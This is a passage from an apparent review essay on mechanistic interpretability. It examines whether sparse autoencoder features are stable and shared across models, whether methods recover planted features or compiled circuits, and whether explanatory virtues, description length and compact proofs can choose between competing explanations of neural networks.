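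They also report that the share of steering attempts that succeeded doubled, from 6.3% to 13.0%. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents they sampled from the penalised SAE, because these had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

Their starting figure of under 2% is surprisingly low. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable across three seeds on the same layer of the same model. They used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions, but Jedryszek and Crook matched fewer than 10% of latents without the penalty even when comparing decoder directions alone. Agreement seems to depend so much on training details that we can learn little about SAEs in general from a single percentage.

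Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute some of the disagreement to the encoder. It estimates all the latents' strengths in one step, and training then adjusts the directions to fit those estimates. Their method instead searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. Across 36 set-ups, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, and the strengths had an average correlation of 0.78, which were 2% and 13% better than the best competing method on each measure. The larger gain for strengths matters because two runs can learn similar directions and still use them on different inputs, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Another method, *Aligned Training* (2026), improves agreement by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

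High agreement can be misleading, though, because a direction with many near-copies is easy to find again. One version of Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on an image model, compared with 0.78 for the full version, but nearly half of its latents were near-copies of others. Dictionaries that agree between seeds can also still differ between sizes. In the full version, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles.

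Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the parts are the network's own. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, needs no random seed. It gives the same directions every time, apart from their signs, as long as the amounts of variation along them differ. In the earlier example of a layer that squares a number, the activations are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the next layer reads only the direction $(1, 2)$. The first principal component, about $(0.88, 0.47)$, accounts for 95% of the variance but is 35 degrees away from the direction the next layer reads.

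SAEs can also repeat this kind of mistake. Every run uses the same text and preference for sparsity, so a combined latent such as "blue square" may return every time, whether or not the network uses it. Rerunning the method with new seeds exposes only errors that come from the seed.

### Do different models share features?

A feature that appears in several independently trained models is harder to dismiss as an accident of one SAE. Each model has its own activation space, so researchers can't compare directions between models as they do between SAE seeds. They usually look instead for latents that are active on the same text.

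*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, so a shared latent could have a different direction in each one. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four. Ognev and colleagues could also add new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each, without changing the dictionary.

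*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar overlap. It maps the activations of different models into a common space and trains one SAE there. On the same input, any two of the four models used to train the SAE shared about 24 of their 32 strongest latents, and so did pairs that included a fifth model not used to train it.

Some of this agreement comes from the training. Ognev and colleagues required all four models to use the same active latents at each step, and trained the dictionary to reconstruct one model's activations from another's latent strengths. When SAEs were trained separately and their latents matched afterwards, the correlations were much weaker. The models were also given the same text, so a latent for nationalities could reflect that text more than anything the models share. A comparison with random networks would help test this too.

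The latents' effects were less similar across models than their meanings. A description that was clear for one model was usually clear for the others (correlation about 0.9). The correlation was only about 0.4 for scores that measure whether changing a latent has the effect its description predicts. Two models can therefore share a latent that is active on the same text and has the same label, but use the information differently.

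## Do the methods recover structure that is known in advance?

Nobody knows which features a language model really has, so a decomposition that predicts well, holds up under interventions or reappears with a new seed can't be checked against the true features. Researchers can instead test a method on a system whose structure they chose themselves. They can then see whether the method finds that structure, and whether high scores on the usual tests are a sign that it has.

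### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

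In the first experiment, all the features were equally common. Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

The second experiment used more realistic frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while ignoring most of the rest. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others, but its explained variance was about the same.

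A rough calculation shows how little a good reconstruction proves here. Given any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies along this direction removes $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of its squared length. If we repeat this 20 times with similar luck, only $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ is left. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain about 90% of the variance, if something searched it this carefully. (An ordinary SAE's encoder chooses all its latents in one step, so it can't.)

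It isn't clear why TopK did so much better. It allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, while BatchTopK, for example, only fixes the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where versions with frozen random parts again performed almost as well as fully trained ones. The researchers conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data.

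TopK's success can also depend on having the right limit. In another synthetic experiment described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, its recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50. Another method, which sets different target activation frequencies for different groups of latents, recovered everything when its targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that this method recovers nearly all of 4,096 planted features in 128 dimensions with three active at a time. Nobody knows the right settings for a language model, and even the right settings don't guarantee recovery, since the three SAEs that failed in the first experiment had them.

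### A more realistic test

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more like language. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, gave them different frequencies, and introduced correlations between them. Many features form hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detects the planted feature closest to it, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a latent that is active exactly when the feature is. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the right labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs don't fully extract. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they think real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features. The 0.88 average therefore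 leaves out at least 12,288 features that had no latent of their own.

The Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, choosing whichever is closest to what is still unexplained. It had the best explained variance but was poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery got worse. We would expect this from the rough calculation, since a crowded space always has some direction close to whatever is left over.

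Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on the same benchmark. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between a planted feature and the closest latent. With 20 active latents, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Similarity to planted features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

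They take this as confirmation that SAEs can reconstruct well without recovering the features. But the SAEs rank in the same order in both columns, so explained variance was a useful guide to which of these SAEs was better, even though a score of 0.80 suggests much better recovery than the SAE achieved. The Matryoshka SAE comes last here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it recovered features best. They used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and they didn't test plain TopK. I would not choose an SAE for a language model based on either ranking.

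### Combined features

Planted features have also helped researchers study why SAEs learn combinations. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the sparsity penalty can both add combined latents like "blue square" and push rare features out of the dictionary. If a layer has three perpendicular features of strength 1 and the SAE has three latents, the SAE could use one latent for each feature. It could also use two latents for features 1 and 2 and the third for their combination, ignoring feature 3.

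As with the blue square, the combined latent incurs a penalty of $1.41\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$, which lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. Ignoring feature 3 adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs but avoids the penalty $\lambda$ on its latent, so the loss rises by $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the decrease is 0.059 and the increase is 0.9. Training therefore favours the combination once the pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as feature 3. A larger dictionary would have room for feature 3, but Till points out that it might fill up with more combinations instead.

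Soon afterwards, a toy experiment produced latents that combined features. Each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes, and a small network represented these four features in two dimensions. It put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these representations mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "blue square". In one set of five SAEs, only one found any of the four features.

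Readers objected that the planted features weren't really there to find. In this version, the colour and shape on each input always had the same strength, so every activation lay exactly on a diagonal. "Blue" was used to generate the data but never appeared by itself in the activations. One of the experimenters agreed, but the objection is weaker for a second version, in which the two strengths varied independently and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. In that version, the activations fill a square with sides parallel to the original axes, so a method that looked for independent directions could have found those axes.

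Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment doesn't have this problem. TopK recovered nearly every feature, so the data contained enough information to find them, but the other three SAEs failed on the same data.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Planted directions test only whether a method can decompose activations. To test methods that look for circuits, researchers need a network whose computation they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short, readable program, such as one that sorts a list or checks brackets, into the weights of a transformer. Programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, so researchers can work out the circuit from the program.

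Circuit-finding methods usually give each connection a score. Researchers measure how well these scores separate the true circuit from everything else using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random connection inside the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUROC for its method, applied to attention heads, on four programs compiled into networks. But each of these networks does only one task, and its weights are very different from those of a trained network.

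The InterpBench benchmark makes the test more realistic. Its developers train a new transformer to match each compiled one. Swapping activations between inputs must have the same effects in both transformers, and training penalises any influence from components outside the known circuit. The new transformer keeps the circuit but has more natural weights and activations, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains. That paper adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits, so researchers can also test explanations of what each component does.

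Existing methods do well on this benchmark. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers. Its median AUROC on 16 other cases was 0.946. A second method, which learns each circuit separately without seeing the answer, reached 0.950, and several established methods scored roughly as well.

These scores are less impressive if the circuit is small. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 49 of the 980 connections outside the circuit score higher than a connection in it. The 20 highest-scoring connections could therefore include many that don't belong to the circuit.

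Testing on a known computation can also reveal that a method reproduces a network's output without reproducing its steps. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose latents can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a small network that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour. For example, if one layer computes "A and B" and the next combines the result with C, a single latent could detect all three at the start and write the answer directly to the later layer. The transcoder's circuit would then omit the intermediate step.

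### Networks with very few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense networks that predicted text equally well.

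One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

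Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because nobody had used this failure to find the explanation that predicted it.

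But the search for small circuits can also produce spurious ones. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on simple English stories, in which sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits. The post also describes a search for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsense task the network had never learned. About 30 nodes were enough to get it right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

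In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits it found did badly when both people had the same gender, although the full network gave the right pronoun 81% of the time.

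The post blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The post also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even when a network is easy to interpret, the interpretation can be wrong. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead. It succeeds for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and for far fewer in dense ones.

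### The same picture drawn in two ways

All these tests assume that a network's internal organisation is more than its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example, comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it does. Each neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

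The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by choosing their favourites from random variations. The second had the same layers and connections but started from random weights and learned to copy the first network's picture by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the copy, changing any of the tested weights only distorts the picture.

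Kumar and colleagues looked at the copy's main directions of variation and changed its weights in random directions, and it still appeared disorganised. This makes it unlikely that the copy has equally tidy parts that don't line up with single neurons but would appear after a simple rotation of the axes, though it doesn't rule out every possible decomposition.

The two networks give the same output for every pixel, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. A method that decomposed both into "eyes", "mouth" and "symmetry" would be describing the picture rather than the networks. The example also gives realists reason to worry, because the network trained in the usual way is the one without obvious parts. But this is a toy example, and people chose the Picbreeder images over many generations, which may have favoured networks that change in orderly ways.

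### From test cases to ordinary networks

Tests on synthetic data assume that linear features exist and check whether an SAE can find them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failure on these tests is informative, because a method that fails when its main assumption is true is unlikely to work when that assumption might be false. Success would be less informative, because real networks may also use curves, planes or tacit rules.

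Failure is informative only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues think that theirs is easier, because their features are independent of one another. But it is also very crowded. If $k$ features of strength 1 are active in $n$ dimensions and their directions are random, the interference when reading any one of them has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{k/n}.$$

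This is about 0.45 in their experiment, nearly half the strength of a real signal, and about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows the figure for a language model, so we can't tell which test is closer to the real problem.

Benchmarks with known circuits have a similar limitation. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, notes that these benchmarks' tasks are fairly simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers can't check whether a method's score on InterpBench predicts its performance on real models.

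Sparse networks are trained on real text or code, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, and they may work differently. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from trained models and makes their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits partly overlapped with the original ones, but some of the computation had moved to new pathways. The paper presents this change as an expected result of training for sparsity. That is reasonable if the aim is a more readable model, but the change is a problem for anyone who wants to use the sparse model to explain the original.

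Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Editing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

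## Can explanatory power decide where prediction cannot?

When two decompositions of a language model pass the same tests, researchers can't look up the right answer, as they can for a network they built themselves. Scientists in other fields often face the same difficulty, and they tend to choose the theory that explains more. A theory has explanatory or organising power if many facts follow from a few assumptions, if it shows how the parts of a system fit together, and if it applies to cases nobody had in mind when proposing it.

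Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe explanation as finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the largest collection of observations. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such an explanation. They cite an experiment in which networks trained on the orbits of planets predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

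Explanatory power can count in favour of a decomposition only if the decomposition explains facts about the network, such as its activations, its mistakes and its responses to interventions. Gravity explains the facts about planets extremely well, but it would be wrong to explain these networks by supposing that they calculate gravitational forces.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect the properties that philosophers of science have valued in explanations and apply them to interpretability. They call these properties explanatory virtues because they think an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true, other things being equal. For example, accuracy is how probable an explanation makes the data researchers already have, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data they collect later.

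The virtue closest to organising power is co-explanation. It compares how probable an explanation $E$ makes several observations together with how probable it makes them one at a time:

$$\log_2\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose two coins both land heads. If $E$ is that the coins are fair and independent, the pair has a probability of 1/4, which is the product of the separate probabilities, so co-explanation is zero. If $E$ is that each coin is fair but the two always match, the pair has a probability of 1/2, which is twice that product, so co-explanation is 1 bit.

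Another virtue, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth predicts one winter a year, but it would predict the same with a different goddess or a different reason for grief. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Changing the tilt would change the predictions, one of which is that Australia has winter during the Greek summer.

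Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit increases

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of the explanation. If we measure both terms in bits, this is minus the length of a message that states the explanation and then uses it to state the data. So this virtue is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, which also rewards short descriptions.

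"Evaluating Explanations" treats simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and it rates four kinds of method by how well each takes account of its full list of virtues. Clustering activations simplifies them but doesn't identify causes. SAEs make testable predictions about new data and use the same dictionary for every activation in a layer. But their explanations may be easy to vary, because some latents have so little effect on later layers that their strengths are practically free parameters, and because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Circuits make predictions about interventions, but researchers mostly study them one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a network, rate highest.

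These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and Jaburi had already co-written a study that used compact proofs. The ratings also apply to methods rather than individual explanations, and a method that rewards simplicity can still produce a bad explanation. Numerical scores would help in comparing two explanations of the same network, and researchers have tried two main ways of calculating them.

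### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. If the SAE has $D$ latents, of which $L_0$ are active at a time, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but it takes more bits to identify each one. A dictionary of intermediate size therefore tends to give the shortest description. The sender also has to transmit the dictionary, but only once.

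For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,000 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison overstates its advantage, because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact.

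They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits, while the densest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which many digits share. This result is encouraging, but it concerns the structure of the images, not the parts of any network that processes them.

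The choice between separate and combined latents turns out to depend on the code. Take the earlier case of 10 colours and 10 shapes, with all 100 combinations equally common and latents that are either on or off:

| Dictionary | What the code allows | Bits per object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 combined latents | Any one latent | $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ |
| 20 separate latents | Any pair of latents | $\log_2 190 \approx 7.57$ |
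| 20 separate latents | One colour and one shape | $\log_2 10 + \log_2 10 \approx 6.64$ |

The sparsity penalty is again lower for the combined latents. The total description is shorter with the separate ones if the code includes the rule that every object has one colour and one shape. Each object then takes the same number of bits to encode with either dictionary, and sending the separate dictionary takes 80 fewer entries.

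Without that rule, the result depends on the amount of data. If each entry is a list of 768 numbers at 7 bits each, leaving out 80 entries saves about 430,000 bits. But the separate latents now take 0.93 bits more per object, so the combined dictionary gives the shorter total description after about 460,000 objects. SAEs often train on hundreds of millions of tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly use a code that treats each latent as independent of the others. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. If they occur independently, one latent for each takes 0.94 bits per input, slightly less than the 0.95 bits for three latents that represent A alone, B alone and both together. If B is present 90% of the time that A is, the three latents take only 0.60 bits, while the two separate latents still take 0.94. This gives a clear rule for when a combined latent is worth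 having, but the rule depends on how often A and B occur together in the data, not on whether later layers use them separately.

The code can also exploit the fact that all birds are animals. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, gives a shorter description than using unrelated latents for birds and for other animals. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit description length with making feature-based explanations unique. But in all these examples, description length picks out a unique explanation only after someone has chosen the code.

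A short description can also be useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that zipping a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires that people can understand each latent by itself and can understand several active latents by combining their separate meanings. This rules out zip files, but it only concerns whether people can understand the description and doesn't show how the network works.

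### Compact proofs

The second approach measures how much computation an explanation saves when we try to prove something about a network. Suppose a network has to combine any two items from a list of 120, and we want to prove that it gets at least 95% of the 14,400 possible pairs right. We could run it on every pair, which requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who did understand it might prove the same thing with much less computation.

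*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this method using small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Greater understanding led to more efficient proofs, and explanations that matched the network better let the proofs guarantee an accuracy closer to the true one. The main obstacle was small errors that follow no pattern. They may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The proofs also gave no new insight into how the networks work.

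To construct such a proof, researchers can first build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate the margin by which it scores the right answer above any wrong one, and an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

A false explanation leads to a weak guarantee because the idealised network differs too much from the real one, but it can't lead to a false guarantee. For example, a proof that guarantees only 0% accuracy is valid but worthless.

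### Two explanations of the same small networks

Researchers have used compact proofs in a real dispute. It began with networks that learn arithmetic on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda and others found that small networks do this with trigonometry. They represent a number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, use these to compute the cosine and sine of $\omega(a+b)$, and give each possible answer $c$ a score based on

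$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that this was a special case of a more general algorithm. It applies to any finite group, which is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and then scores each possible answer $c$ by

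$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is largest for the correct answer. On the clock, the matrices are rotations, and the score works out to $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$.

This account brought the trigonometry and many other tasks under one algorithm. It also made successful predictions. In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores for the 120 possible answers. When the researchers kept only that part of the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%. But the account couldn't predict which representations a particular network would learn, and these varied between training runs.

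Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. One neuron, for example, helps determine whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5. One of the two rearrangements moves the object to an intermediate position, and the other must move it from there to position 5. The network assigns a value from −4 to 4 to each possible move in each rearrangement. The two values cancel exactly when the moves fit together, so if they don't cancel, the answer can't be a rearrangement that puts object 1 in position 5.

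There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each object and position, and together they identify any of the 120 rearrangements. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5 a coset. According to this account, the network eliminates cosets until only the correct answer fits, without multiplying matrices.

Both teams supported their accounts with experiments that changed parts of the network. Stander and colleagues remarked that it was hard to be confident of an interpretation even for such a simple and well-understood task.

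In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the team that defended distributed alignment search) then found structure that both teams had missed. Of the larger representations, the one networks learn most often has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each of the 120 matrices only rearranges those points. With four objects instead of five, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron deals with one pair of points, so five points require $5^2 = 25$ neurons.

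This explains what both teams saw. A neuron follows a single representation because its points belong to that representation, and its inputs take only a few values because there are only a few points. It also explains a puzzling earlier result, that networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The common one needs at least 5 points and the rare one at least 10, so the rare one requires 100 neurons instead of 25.

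Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects and tried to prove each one's accuracy. Checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds, while the proof based on sets of points took 0.75. This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account, because it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

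Interventions had been less decisive. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network for which they knew the coset account was false, and the effects were still in the same direction. So those experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak support for it.

The failed proofs also call for caution, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal account into a proof. They acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic about the parts that the coset account leaves open. Failing to prove a tight guarantee is therefore not strong evidence against an explanation, although proving one is strong evidence for it.

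Explanatory power did not decide between the two original accounts, because both teams had made correct observations and every network that Wu and colleagues examined fitted both sets. Looking for a single account of all these observations led to a better explanation, which the proofs then tested. The proofs also revealed that networks satisfying both earlier descriptions didn't all work in the same way, which the earlier tests had missed. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 departed from their explanation, for example because some of the pairs of points had no neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) continues this work by studying how training leads to such representations when a network sees every possible pair.

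These networks have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

### Does understanding come at the cost of accuracy?

In the group networks, the explanation that organised the most facts also gave the best guarantees. Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that scientists can't always have both. She borrows the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculations.

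One of her examples is decoding movements from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls them. For almost three decades, researchers used a rule in which each neuron has a preferred direction, and the intended movement is the sum of these directions, weighted by how fast the neurons fire. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires rapidly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The rule falsely assumes that the preferred directions are evenly distributed. Artificial neural networks have since made better predictions, but even the people who build them can't tell what they will predict without running them.

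Vision research has followed a similar course. Simple models predicted how cells in the retina respond to dots and bars of light but failed on natural scenes. A neural network trained on the cells' responses to random flicker predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well, but it didn't give researchers a formula for what the cells compute.

Chirimuuta doubts that interpretability could remove this trade-off by explaining the neural networks. Even if researchers could write out the function a network has learned, it would be nonlinear and have many more terms than the old models, so they still couldn't see its consequences at a glance. She expects the trade-off where a system is complicated and nonlinear and where people want predictions that hold outside the laboratory, though not everywhere in science. Both conditions apply to large language models.

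Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't require truth. Models that simplify and distort a complicated system help people understand it, and a more accurate model may help them less. If so, the fact that an explanation makes a network understandable is poor evidence that the parts it describes are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree. They recommend the explanatory virtues because they think these lead towards the truth.

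Compact proofs offer a partial answer. The idealised network in such a proof also distorts the real one, but the proof limits how far the two networks' scores can differ. A simplification with a known margin of error can provide understanding without hiding what it leaves out. The motor cortex models had no such limit, and neither do current explanations of large language models.

### Tidy explanations that may be false

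Explanatory power is also a risky guide because people are good at inventing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it can be too easy to find a mechanistic story about a large network.

An explanation that connects many facts isn't necessarily safer to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research on conspiracy theories, which are often unusually good at connecting apparently unrelated facts through a hidden cause. These theories usually lack simplicity, because they need many special assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. The case for organising power therefore relies heavily on being able to measure simplicity.

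That measure depends partly on our language. If we have words for "blue" and "square", then "blue square" is a combination of the two, but in a language with a single basic word for each coloured shape, "blue" would have to be defined by a long list of those words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, and they describe the choice of a simplicity measure for interpretability as an open question. Possible measures include the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these may rank the same explanations differently.

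Computer scientists have a partial solution for the last of these measures. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, however much data the program produces. If one explanation needs one bit fewer per token than another, it will be shorter in any language once there is enough data. But if two dictionaries need the same number of bits per token and differ only in their number of entries, the choice of language could change which one is shorter overall.

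Some explanations tie even when everyone agrees on the measure, as with two circuits that play identical roles. A subtler tie occurs in the group networks, over the weights that connect one input to one neuron. For those weights, the description in terms of points is logically equivalent to the two earlier descriptions combined, so no fact about them could be a reason to prefer it, though it may be more illuminating. Its advantage is that it also describes how different neurons work together, which the earlier descriptions left unclear.

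### Catalogues

The main argument against relying on prediction alone is that a long enough list can match almost any data. Lewis Smith, who argued against the strong feature hypothesis, raised this objection to ever larger SAE dictionaries. In the extreme case, an SAE with a separate latent for every activation in its training data would reconstruct those activations perfectly without helping anyone understand the network better.

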